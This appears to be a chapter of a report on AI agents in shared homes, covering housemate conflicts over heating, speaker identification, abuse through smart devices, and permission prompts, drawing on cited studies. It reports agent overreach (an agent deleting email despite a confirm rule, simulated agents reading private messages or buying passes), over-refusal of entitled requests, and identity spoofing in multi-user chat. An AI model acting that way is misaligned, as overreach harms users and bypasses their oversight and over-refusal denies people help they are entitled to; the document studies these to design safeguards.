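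Discussion takes time, and the heating may need to be set while Ben is on a plane. Discussion can also favor the more confident person, or the one who controls the account. The proposed software keeps the existing methods, which settle conflicts automatically, through discussion or with a mixture of both, but it also considers temporary needs such as illness, exams and guests. When a conflict would otherwise go to discussion, the software automatically adapts to the person with the special need. This reduces discussion, but somebody still has to tell the system that Ben is ill.

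### 19 or 23 degrees

Ana wants the living room at 19 degrees in the evening and Ben wants it at 23. Each can tolerate one degree either way, so Ana is comfortable from 18 to 20 degrees and Ben from 22 to 24. The ranges don't overlap, and compromising on the average, 21, leaves both uncomfortable.

| Method | Temperature | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 21 | 1 degree too warm | 1 degree too cold |
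| Ana's priority | 19 | Content | 3 degrees too cold |
| Ana's priority, moved as far as she can tolerate | 20 | Content | 2 degrees too cold |
| Turns | 20 and 22 on alternate evenings | Content every other evening, otherwise 2 degrees too warm | Content every other evening, otherwise 2 degrees too cold |
| Asking | Perhaps 20 in the living room and 22 in the study | Content in the living room | Content in the study |

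Kratos+ would propose a range halfway between Ana's and Ben's, from 20 to 22 degrees. Within that range, only 20 would suit Ana and only 22 would suit Ben. A thermostat set to a range usually heats a room only to the lower end, so if they both agreed to this compromise, the room would stay near 20 in winter, as Ana wants.

The average looks fair because it splits the discomfort equally, but it doesn't reduce the total. Suppose discomfort is the number of degrees by which the room is outside a person's range. At any temperature *T* between 20 and 22, Ana's discomfort is *T* − 20 and Ben's is 22 − *T*, and these always add up to 2. If the agent multiplies them by weights *w*, it looks for the temperature that minimizes

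*w*(Ana) × (*T* − 20) + *w*(Ben) × (22 − *T*)

With equal weights, every temperature from 20 to 22 is equally good. If Ana's weight is even slightly higher, the best temperature is 20, and if Ben's is higher, it is 22. A tiny bias towards the account holder would therefore give Ana her preferred temperature every evening.

The result also depends on how much discomfort each extra degree adds. If being two degrees too cold is much more than twice as bad as being one degree too cold, 21 is the best choice after all. The agent would have to ask Ana and Ben to find out.

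Taking turns choosing the temperature avoids the bias. Over 30 evenings, Ana and Ben would each be comfortable on 15. Keeping the room at 20 degrees would make Ana comfortable on all 30 and Ben on none, while at 21 degrees neither would be comfortable on any evening. Taking turns works less well if Ben is out on his evenings or if one of them is ill.

Under a rule of access first and review later, Ben could set the room to 22 degrees and the agent would tell Ana. If she turned it back down to 20, the agent would notify Ben, and it would have to recognize the disagreement and stop changing the temperature.

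Asking can uncover a solution that the other methods miss. Ben may be cold only because he sits still at his desk in the evening, in which case turning on the study heater would solve the problem. But if the agent asks every evening, the residents will soon stop answering. It makes more sense to ask once, save what they agree on, and ask again only when something changes. Until they answer, the agent could alternate between 20 and 22 degrees.

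### Knowing who is speaking

To use any of these methods, an agent has to know who made a request. A message from Ben's phone is reasonably good evidence, but a voice in the kitchen is weaker evidence and may not even come from someone in the room. A Burger King television commercial, for example, set off Google Home speakers (He et al.). When Zeng and Roesner ran their study, neither Google Home nor the Amazon Echo authenticated spoken commands, so anyone could get around the app's restrictions by speaking to an Echo.

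An agent can create a similar gap. Kratos+ can enforce its policies at the home's router, where it identifies people by the phone or tablet that sends the command. If Ana, Ben and Mia all use the same agent, their commands all reach the router from that agent, and Kratos+ can't tell them apart unless the agent's program passes on who made each request.

Language models have a related weakness. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, explain that the usual chat format has one role for "the user". When several people write, the program puts all their messages into that role, each labeled with a name. To the model, "Ben" is just a word in the text. If the program lets people type the names themselves, Mia could write "Ben" in front of her own request.

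Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated offices. In one test, people with different levels of authority made requests, and the model had to carry out the right ones. Most models did worse when the requests conflicted:

| Model | Accuracy when requests agreed | Accuracy when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94 percent | 91 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 percent | 87 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 percent | 62 percent |

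In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol guarded confidential information while some people falsely claimed to have permission. It almost never leaked anything, but it scored only 60 out of 100 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. An agent in Ana's home could likewise refuse Ben's reasonable requests because the account is Ana's.

The best models handled the conflicts fairly well, and newer ones may do better. But an office has a clear hierarchy, and the models received it as part of the test. Ana and Ben have no hierarchy for the agent to apply. Yang and colleagues warn against treating seniority as the natural basis for authority. They recommend checks outside the model, a way for people to contest the agent's decisions, and an explicit policy based on things like ownership, delegation and consent.

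### Conflicts that nobody has noticed

Ana might tell the agent in March to keep the house cool in the evenings, and Ben might tell it in October that he likes to work in a warm room. They may not know about each other's requests. A wall display would show them both the current setting, but an agent can store both requests and act on whichever it finds first.

Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, tested how well AI agents resolve conflicts between people's preferences in three scenarios, including one about housemates sharing a thermostat. Each scenario had 60 rules describing three people's schedules and preferences, with 12 conflicts among them. A single agent based on GPT-4 found only about half of the relevant information in some cases, and its success at resolving conflicts fell to about 30 percent in the worst scenario. A group of agents did much better when some only looked up preferences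 and another made the plan.

Much of the single agent's trouble came from missing information, because it couldn't settle a conflict between two preferences when it had found only one. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 at searching long records, but a household doesn't have to rely on that. Ordinary code can store each preference with a person, a device and a time, then give the model every preference about the thermostat before it changes the temperature.

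The agent may also need information that nobody has given it. In the third test by Yang and colleagues, a model had to arrange a meeting by finding out when everyone was free. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80 percent of cases overall, 85 percent when people gave their full availability at the start and 75 percent when they revealed only part of it. Asking Ana and Ben about the heating is a similar task, because people tend to say "I'm cold" without saying which temperatures they could tolerate.

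An agent that finds a conflict should explain it before changing anything. *SHACR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model explains conflicts between automations in ordinary language and proposes a repair. The system applies the repair only after a user approves it, then checks whether the conflict is gone. In a shared home, it also matters who approves. If the repair cancels Ben's rule, Ana's approval alone shouldn't be enough. A trial of MAP's system with 12 people also showed that it was important for users to check the proposed solutions.

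### The requirement for shared homes

The agent should keep a separate record of each person's permissions and preferences, and the permissions should cover actions rather than whole devices. Ordinary code should attach the person's identity to each request and check their permissions. If the agent can't tell who is speaking, it should allow only actions that would be harmless no matter who requested them. When two people with equal say want different things, the agent should tell both about the conflict rather than defer to the account owner, offer options based on what each can tolerate, and save their decision so that either can reopen it.

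Several studies, mostly surveys, support setting separate permissions for different people and actions. Small studies in real homes suggest that cooperative families prefer to settle disagreements themselves. No study has compared giving one person priority, taking turns, negotiating and asking the household in homes where an agent controls the heating, so the choice between them rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

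Ana's household can start with very few rules. Anyone in the house can change the lights and play music. Mia can adjust the heating in her own room, and Jo's door code works on the days she cleans. Ana and Ben have an equal say over the living room, and the agent alternates between 20 and 22 degrees until they tell it what they have agreed. Ben should also be able to use his own phone to see and correct what the agent has recorded about him, without asking Ana to log in.

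## Protecting people who did not choose the agent

Ben can check what the agent has recorded about him only as long as Ana lets him. As the account holder, she could disconnect his phone, search his messages through the agent, and have it tell her whenever he leaves the house. Limits on access and checks on commands wouldn't stop her, because they exist to make the agent do what the account holder wants. This hardly affects Ana and Ben, who get along, but it can be dangerous in a home where one partner controls the other.

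### How researchers found cases of abuse

Abuse through home devices often goes unreported, and there is no official register of cases. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) reports on work with New York City's support centers for survivors of domestic violence, which included focus groups with 39 survivors and interviews with 50 professionals, among them social workers, lawyers and police officers. *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Abuse* (Alves Leitao, 2021) draws on interviews, posts from survivors' online forums, and workshops in which survivors and support workers examined the threats from smart-home devices and designed ways to reduce them.

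For *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) instead ran 25,000 Google queries, read 320 of the resulting pages and found 162 relevant ones, which mentioned 32 kinds of device. Some of these pages described hypothetical abuse rather than actual cases. The most detailed accounts of abuse involving home devices come from *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with three survivors and 17 advocates who support survivors professionally. Together, the interviewees described 39 instances of abuse.

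These studies show how abuse happens but not how often. All the survivors in the New York study were women, and most of the people in the 2023 interviews were white women from the Midwest. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a page from Australia's online safety regulator, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 adults, in which 51 percent had experienced some form of abuse through technology. Of those, 37 percent said it had involved a current or former partner, or about 19 percent of all adults. That figure covers every kind of technology, and abuse through home devices is less common than abuse through phones and online accounts.

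### What abusers did with devices and accounts

Eleven of the 20 people whom Stephenson and colleagues interviewed described abusers watching a partner through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the partner knew about. Couples had often bought these devices for a good reason, such as checking on a pet. Some abusers kept watching after they moved out. Others used thermostats and lights to harass people. In one case, flickering lights kept a woman awake and the changing temperature raised her energy bill. One abuser changed the code on a shared smart lock and locked the other person out.

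Another abuser used a smart speaker to find out when a woman would be at the grocery store and confronted her there. This case is the closest to what a personal agent could do, because the abuser used an ordinary household plan to find her.

Shared accounts cause similar trouble. In the New York study, 27 participants described abusers who controlled a victim's digital accounts, often through a family phone plan, and 28 described victims who had shared passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Ben agreed to connect his inbox to Ana's agent out of trust, much as those victims did, and the connection would remain if the relationship went bad.

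Freed and colleagues call this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who signs in properly and does harm through the ordinary screens and menus. Security systems are mostly designed to keep out people who lack the password, but an abusive partner often has it and may also legally own the device. In their web study, Stephenson and colleagues consider abuse hardest to prevent when the owner uses a visible device for its main purpose. For example, a thermostat has to let its owner turn the heating down, whether the owner wants to save money or punish someone.

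An agent could make such monitoring much easier. Someone who wants to track a partner's movements through the garage door's history now has to check an app every day. An agent could combine records from the door, the calendar and the inbox, and send a summary each evening. All these studies predate today's personal agents, so they can't show whether agents make abuse more common.

The model might refuse to help with an abusive request, but only if it recognizes the abuse. According to *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to coercive control, partners who want someone's location seldom give control as the reason and instead talk about love, worry or protection. "Tell me when Ben gets home safely" could come from a caring partner or a controlling one. A fixed rule would be more dependable. The agent would report one adult's movements to another only if the first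 adult had approved it from their own account. A frightened person might still approve, so the rule would reduce the danger but not remove it.

### Teenagers, guests, tenants and domestic workers

Much of what researchers know about permissions for these groups comes from asking device owners what other people should be allowed to do. There is less evidence from the people themselves, but it suggests that they often don't know what a home records. According to a later summary by Zeng and Roesner, *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes* (Zeng, Mare and Roesner, 2017) found that some people were unaware that cameras were automatically sending notifications to their landlord. Others in that study felt they had lost privacy because the people they lived with could follow their behavior through the home's logs.

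Zeng and Roesner also summarize earlier research in which parents and teenagers had conflicting goals for surveillance at the front door. A parent may want to know that Mia is home, while Mia may not want a record of who came with her. A child's device can also cause problems when parents are separated. Participants in the New York study described at least ten cases in which abusers gave a phone or another device to a child they shared with the survivor, which let them reach the survivor or learn what was happening in the survivor's home. The survivor may have no right to take the device away, because the abuser is legally entitled to contact the child. An agent on a child's tablet could be used in the same way, especially if it can pick up sound in the room or control devices there.

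Guests who object to being recorded can usually leave. The others have more to lose by refusing. A tenant may need the apartment, Mia can't move out, and Jo could lose a day's work every week. If Ana asks Jo whether the agent may record when she arrives, Jo will probably agree whether or not she minds, so her agreement is weak evidence that the recording is acceptable. It would be fairer for the agent to record only what the household needs, such as whether the cleaning happened, so that Jo has less to object to.

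There is less evidence about domestic workers than about other people who did not choose the agent. Designers have mostly focused on restricting these workers' access, for example by letting a cleaner control devices only while inside the house.

### Messages from people outside the home

An inbox contains information about people who have never been in the home. When Jo wrote to ask if she could come on Thursday, she might have explained that her son had a hospital appointment. Ben agreed to let the agent read his mail, but neither Jo nor her son, who didn't write the message, agreed to that.

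*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which analyzes an EU law proposed in 2017, gives a similar example. Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyze their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a lot about Carol, who never agreed to the analysis. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommended a provision that processing based on a user's consent must not harm the rights of other people the messages concern.

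*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate a particular person, explains the problem using Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. People share information under the norms of one setting, and their consent doesn't carry over to another setting with different rules. Jo told Ben about the appointment to explain a change of day. She would expect him to tell Ana, but she might not expect an AI company to store the message, train a model on it or have to hand it over in a legal case.

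The opposing view is that people have always shared the messages they receive. Ben could read Jo's email aloud at dinner or forward it to a friend. Managers have secretaries who open their mail, and email services scan messages for spam. AP reported in October 2026 that many people already let agents organize their emails and texts. If every sender had to consent first, an agent could hardly handle an inbox, and a blind person who relies on an assistant to read their mail would need permission from everyone who wrote to them.

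This argument is convincing when the agent reads a message to do what it asks. Jo wrote because she wanted the cleaning moved, and she is better off if the agent moves it. The argument is much less convincing when the agent keeps her son's appointment in its memory or builds a profile of Jo from years of messages. Common practice shows that recipients are comfortable with sharing, but it is weak evidence of what senders would accept. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use a message for the task it concerns and then keep only the result, in this case the new cleaning date in the calendar.

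*Who are you?* proposes stronger controls inside messaging platforms, since a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and withdraw access later. However, one person's refusal limits how another can manage their own messages. Email would also be harder to cover than a single messaging app, because the two people often use different providers. The researchers removed other people's names in their own system, but note that this can limit what the system can recall. If the agent can't see Jo's name, it may not find her message when Ana asks about the cleaning.

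### Visible signs and notice

eSafety lists three features that many smart devices lack: a signal that a sensor is active, an accessible list of the people and devices with access, and a sign that a device is sharing data or functions with others. For an agent, this could mean a light on the kitchen speaker and a screen in the hall that names the devices the agent controls and the people who can give it instructions. Neither should require Ana's login.

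A visible sign can conflict with a product's purpose, as it has with trackers. In 2022 Tile, which makes tags for finding lost things, let people scan for unknown tags nearby. A year later it added an anti-theft mode that hides a tag from those scans, because thieves could also use the scans to find tags on stolen items. Owners who want this mode must prove their identity and agree that Tile may share their details with the police if it suspects stalking. After Apple made its tags beep to warn people, sellers offered modified ones with the speaker disabled. An abuser could likewise cover the light on a smart speaker, so the sign should also appear somewhere the account holder doesn't control, such as each resident's own phone.

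A light also doesn't show what the agent is reading. Written notice can explain more. Jo could receive a message with her door code explaining that an agent manages the code and how long it keeps the record of her visits. Notifying everyone who emails the household would add clutter to every conversation and reveal that Ana uses an agent, even to people who have no reason to know. Notice alone also doesn't give anyone a choice, so it is most useful when the person can act on it, such as by asking for deletion or phoning Ben instead.

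### A physical override

A dial on the thermostat, a switch on the wall and a knob on the inside of the front door let anyone present override the agent, even if they don't have an account. A device that works only through an app can take this ability away. One survivor in the 2023 interviews got stuck trying to reset smart bulbs because there was nothing on them to press.

A manual override has to last for a while. If Ben turns the heating up by hand at 20:00 and the agent restores its schedule at 20:05, the dial is useless. After a manual change, the thermostat itself should ignore remote commands for a set time, perhaps two hours, and nobody should be able to turn this off from an app.

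Manual overrides have drawbacks. Mia could overheat her room for two hours, and a heater that someone turned on by hand and forgot would stay on. Overrides also don't protect anyone from an abuser who is in the house and can turn the same dial. Locks need more care, because an outside key that always works would also work for a former partner who kept a copy. The inside knob should always let people out, while the household decides separately who can get in. The evidence for overrides is indirect. Researchers have recorded harm to people who couldn't control their own heating and lights, but none of these studies tested whether manual controls would have prevented it.

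### Leaving a shared account safely

One survivor whom Stephenson and colleagues interviewed stayed in the family home with the children after separating. The survivor wanted to end the former partner's access to the video doorbell, which was linked to the survivor's Amazon account and the partner's Ring account. Amazon said it couldn't unlink the accounts without the partner's Ring password. The survivor also tried to move the smart bulbs into their own name and learned that the divorce court would have to settle it.

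Removing access can also provoke the abuser. The account may send an email about the change, or the abuser may notice that a camera feed has gone dark. Some people live with the surveillance because they fear something worse. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. Removing access can be harmful in one phase and essential in another. While Ben lived with an abusive partner, disconnecting his inbox might have put him at risk. After he left, leaving it connected could have revealed his new address.

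A safe exit would let Ben disconnect his inbox, calendar and phone from the agent without Ana's approval and without an automatic message to her. He could choose when to do it, ideally after talking to a support worker, as eSafety advises. The exit wouldn't stay secret for long, because Ana would notice that the agent could no longer find his appointments. The agent could make his exit less obvious by giving the same message for every missing calendar, whether someone had removed it or the connection had failed, but that would make ordinary faults harder to fix.

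Devices that stay in the house are harder to handle. Stephenson and colleagues propose that anyone living in a home should be able to control the devices that watch or control it, and that anyone who has moved out should not. They allow for exceptions, such as children and guests. This rule would have solved the doorbell problem. But it could favor an abuser who stays while the other person flees to a shelter, and someone could falsely report that a partner had moved out. A system that automatically detected who was living there would have to track everyone's presence, which would create another means of surveillance.

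Phone plans offer a precedent. A survivor in the New York study couldn't transfer her number because the phone was in her husband's name. In 2022 the United States passed the Safe Connections Act, which makes it easier for survivors to separate from a plan they share with an abuser. In the 2023 interviews, participants described restraining orders that required abusers to leave the house but didn't explicitly require them to give up control of the devices inside.

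### Logs that protect people and logs that expose them

An advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman whose partner was harassing her through the thermostat. The woman knew who was doing it but had no proof, because the thermostat didn't record who had changed the temperature. Ring's doorbell recorded when someone watched the live video, but the record didn't name the viewer, and any user could delete it. The researchers recommend logs that name the person and that nobody can alter.

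However, five of their 20 participants described abusers who used activity logs or notifications from alarms, garage doors and lights to follow someone's movements. One survivor turned off the alarm system's notifications before leaving so that the partner would be slower to notice. A log that nobody could delete might have recorded this change.

An agent's log could contain both kinds of information:

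| Entry | How it helps | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lowered the heating from her office at 14:10 | Ben can show who did it | Little about Ben |
| Ana asked the agent to search Ben's inbox at 15:30 | Ben learns that she looked | Little about Ben, if the entry leaves out what she found |
| Ben unlocked the front door at 16:05 | Someone can check that the lock worked | When Ben came home |
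| Jo's code opened the door at 9:10 | It can settle a dispute about her hours | When Jo arrives every week |

The first two entries record someone using power over another person, so they should be detailed and hard to delete. Ben should be able to see them and save a copy somewhere safe. The last two record people's movements, so they should expire quickly, and the agent shouldn't be able to compile them into a history of one person's day. The two kinds of entry can overlap. If Ben turns up the thermostat by hand, an entry that names him also shows that he was home.

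### The requirement for people who did not choose the agent

Everyone living in a home should be able to work its lights and heating by hand and leave through its doors, and neither the agent nor the account holder should be able to prevent this. They should be able to see what the agent controls and who directs it. The agent should share one adult's messages or movements with another only while the first adult approves, and withdrawing approval shouldn't require the account holder's help or send them an alert. The agent should use messages from outsiders only for the task they concern. Before release, companies should have testers try to misuse the agent against someone in the same home, a practice that eSafety calls abusability testing.

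There is good evidence that rightful account holders can cause serious harm and that victims struggle to remove their access, because interviews, focus groups and web searches all found both problems. Most of the protections are still proposals. They may also interfere with each other, so a company that adds one should check with survivors and advocates that it doesn't put someone at risk in another way.

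The changes for Ana's household are small. Turning the thermostat dial overrides the agent for two hours, and Ben can disconnect his inbox from his own phone. Mia knows which of her comings and goings her parents can see. Jo gets a short note with her door code, and the agent deletes the times of her visits after a month.

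## Deciding when the agent must ask

Several of the safeguards so far end with the agent asking someone in the home for permission, such as to unlock the front door or share Ben's messages. Asking protects people only if they read the question and refuse when they should. If the agent asks about everything, people may start approving without reading, but if it rarely asks, it may do things nobody wanted.

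### Prompts, reviewers and standing rules

Suppose Ana tells the agent to rearrange a visit from Jo, her cleaner. The agent tries to message Jo and to read Ana's bank transactions to check when she last paid Jo. If Ana has to approve every action, she gets two prompts. An automatic reviewer would compare each action with her request, and it might allow the message but ask her about the bank records, which she never mentioned. With standing rules, Ana decides in advance which kinds of action the agent may take without asking, which need her approval, and which are forbidden. If she allowed messages and forbade reading bank records, she would get no prompts.

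Approving every action herself lets Ana make each decision but takes the most attention. A reviewer saves her effort but can misjudge an action, especially when her request was ambiguous. Standing rules require the most thought at the start, when she knows least about what the agent will do. She also still has to decide each time an "ask" rule prompts her.

As with limits on access, a program outside the model has to enforce whichever arrangement the user chooses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions an agent that began deleting its user's email even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

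### Sorting actions by consequence

Ana can't write a rule for each of the hundreds of tools an agent might use, and the tools' technical names would mean little to her. Yan instead groups actions by their consequences, using three properties. The first is what the action does, such as reading, changing, deleting, sending, spending or controlling something physical. The second is whether it involves sensitive data, such as health, financial or location records. The third is whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own files and accounts.

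Whether the agent must ask also depends on whether someone can undo the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a check that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The check first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then lets through anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. If the sorting is too coarse, it stops harmless actions, and if it is too fine, somebody has to keep a long list up to date.

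In Ana's home, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Sensitive data | Who else it affects | Can Ana undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim a lamp | None | People in the room | Yes, at once | Allow |
| Move an email to the trash | Perhaps | Usually nobody | Yes, for a while | Allow |
| Delete an email permanently | Perhaps | Usually nobody | No | Ask |
| Send Jo a message | Perhaps | Jo | No | Allow for the cleaning, otherwise ask |
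| Read bank transactions | Financial | Perhaps people she pays | No | Never |
| Unlock the front door | None | Everyone at home | She can lock it again, but someone may already be inside | Never at night, otherwise ask |

Reading can do harm even though it changes nothing, because Ana can't take back what the agent has already seen or passed on, so the table needs a separate column for the sensitivity of the data. The kind of action isn't enough to decide whether the agent must ask either, since many people would call the actions in both email rows "deleting".

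### A simulated day with seven cases of overreach

Yan compared the three arrangements in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software. Each person supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions, which covered a morning of email, a trip to the airport and an evening of travel plans. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

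In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 had an automatic reviewer that let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Yan had generated the reviewer's decisions in advance with Claude Sonnet 5. The remaining 35 set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

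| | Approval of every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60 percent | 54 percent | 40 percent |
| Overreach actions carried out per person, out of seven | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Each per-person figure is the number of overreach actions that went through divided by the number of people in the group. The 34 people who were asked to approve every action approved 96 overreach actions, or about 2.8 each. The 44 people with the reviewer approved 142, or about 3.2 each. The 35 people with standing rules approved 133, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, for a total of 148, or about 4.2 per person.

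Standing rules therefore gave the weakest protection, even though people had written the rules themselves. They led to fewer prompts than approving everything, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. All three arrangements let most of the required actions through, so the other two didn't stop more overreach simply by blocking everything. People felt about equally in control in all three groups, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well an arrangement protects someone.

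### Why the standing rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, their rules allowed or blocked few actions in advance, and the agent asked them about most of its overreach. They approved 67 percent (133 of 199) of the overreach actions they were asked about.

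The same actions got fewer approvals in the other groups:

| Overreach action | Approved when asked: every action | Approved when asked: reviewer | Approved when asked: standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88 percent | 84 percent | 100 percent |
| Read private messages | 35 percent | 43 percent | 74 percent |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35 percent | 41 percent | 65 percent |
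| Add $12 travel insurance | 35 percent | 50 percent | 61 percent |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32 percent | 39 percent | 61 percent |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35 percent | 36 percent | 59 percent |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21 percent | 30 percent | 48 percent |

Part of the gap arises because ten people had chosen "never" for private information, so only the more permissive participants were asked about it. But the figure of 4.2 actions per person includes everyone in the group, so this selection can't explain the overall result. Yan's study can't show why people approved more. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad actions, or relaxed because they had already made a careful decision.

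Some of this overreach may have been welcome, since nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. Leaving that action out lowers the totals to about 1.9, 2.4 and 3.3 per person, but the order stays the same. Other approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day, when they answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask" rule had earlier said "never" to the action that later came up, and in 24 of these they approved it anyway. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but a household shouldn't assume that people will enforce their own limits when a prompt appears.

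The ten "never" rules for private information blocked 20 overreach actions and no actions that the tasks required. The six for spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 overreach actions, but also 11 required ones. A broad "never" suits things that the agent has no reason to do, but sending messages needs a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to Jo about the cleaning. Yan's script contained no task that needed private data, so the private-information rules would do worse in a household that asks its agent for help with budgeting.

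The study has important weaknesses. Its scripted day took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to standing rules to enlarge that group, so assignment was not fully random. The result was similar among the 94 people who remained from the first round, where standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action. In the full sample, the adjusted gap was 20 points. That gap remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the reviewer did not. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that these standing rules protected people less than approving every action did, but not that they protected people less than the reviewer did. Rules with narrower categories might do better.

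### Letting a model sort the tools

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. For the simulated day, Yan sorted the actions by hand. Yan also built a program that sits between an agent and its tools, to test whether a model could do this sorting for real tools. Claude Sonnet 5 labels each tool's consequences based on its name, description and list of inputs, and ordinary code then applies the user's rules. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. If no rule matches or the model is unsure, the program asks the user.

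Yan tested the model on 100 tools that three people had labeled independently. It identified the main kind of action correctly for 90 percent of them and the complete set of actions for 69 percent. In a simulation using all 120 labeled tools, a "never" rule missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. The model was seldom unsure, even when it was wrong. Asking the user whenever it was unsure reduced the share of missed tools from 14 to 11 percent but increased the number of unnecessary interruptions.

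Yan chose many of these tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so the error rate for ordinary tools is probably lower, but Yan didn't test tools with misleading descriptions. Each label also applies to a whole tool, so it can't distinguish a message to Jo from a message to a stranger. When the model labeled ten difficult tools ten times each, five of the tools got different action labels on different runs.

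This is too unreliable for a front door. But a home has only a few dangerous devices, so a manufacturer or a person can label those by hand, and a model could suggest labels for the rest. A real system should also ask before any action that no rule covers, as Yan's program does. The four categories in Yan's experiment left out physical actions, so if the script had included unlocking a door, that action would have run without a prompt.

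### Predicting what a person would answer

An agent could learn from people's earlier answers instead of asking them to write rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant to share their data with various tools. For each piece of data, participants could share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or refuse forever. The researchers included some data that the task didn't need and warned participants that this might happen.

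Participants chose "always" for 56 percent of requests about entertainment, 42 percent about the smart home and 22 percent about finance. When they wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time. An agent that learned from these answers would overshare too.

Wu and colleagues built a predictor that combines a person's own history with the choices of people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1 percent of the time. A program that always shared would have been right 69 percent of the time, because people had allowed sharing in that proportion of the test decisions. Without the person's history, the predictor was right only 66.9 percent of the time. With answers from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7 percent.

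The predictor's mistakes matter more than its average accuracy, because it would have shared 15.2 percent of the data that people wanted to withhold. When it decided only the cases it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but those cases made up just 25.9 percent of requests. If Ana's agent made 20 requests a day, the predictor would decide about five of them and leave her with 15 prompts, and it would make about two mistakes a week (20 × 0.259 × 0.056 × 7).

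The test left out every answer in which the person wanted to be asked again next time, so it covered only cases where people had already made up their minds. Ana would most need help with the cases it left out. Prediction looks useful for deciding whether the agent may tell a music app what she likes, where a mistake would do little harm, but it would be a poor way to decide who can see her bank records.

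### Approving a plan or each step

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan before it starts, which replaces many prompts with one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that handled six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and booking a trip. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could check and correct each step as it ran, some could do both, and some neither.

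Three of the six plans contained a flaw, and most people didn't notice. Of the participants who saw these plans but couldn't edit them, 79 to 97 percent trusted them, depending on the task and the group. Editing helped in one of these tasks, which involved two currency exchanges. The original plan put both exchanges in one step, so the assistant always missed one. When participants could edit the plan, the assistant completed both exchanges for 10 to 13 percent of them. But participants also damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, success fell from 95 to 75 percent when participants edited the plan and the assistant then ran it unsupervised.

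Letting users check each step made a clear difference only in the trip task, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even there, success rose from about 5 percent to just 22 percent. Being involved in either stage also took users more mental effort.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents. Newer agents probably write fewer bad plans, so an edit is more likely to do harm. The findings about the participants are less dated. Participants found neat, plausible plans convincing whether or not the plans were right, and a better model will write even more convincing ones. Approving a plan is a good way for Ana to check that the agent has understood her, but it shouldn't count as permission for every action in the plan. If the plan includes unlocking the door for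 a delivery on Thursday, the agent should still ask her on Thursday before unlocking it.

### Prompt fatigue

The best evidence that people stop reading frequent prompts comes from software developers, who have used agents heavily for longer than most households. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped paying attention after a series of similar requests, and another approved requests without much thought when rushed.

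These are self-reports, so carelessness may be more common than they suggest. Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of prompts, but this alone doesn't show that people are careless. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action correctly allowed 94 percent of the required ones and still refused 60 percent of the overreach. A careful person will approve nearly every request if the agent's requests are nearly always sensible, but the danger is that they will get very little practice at refusing.

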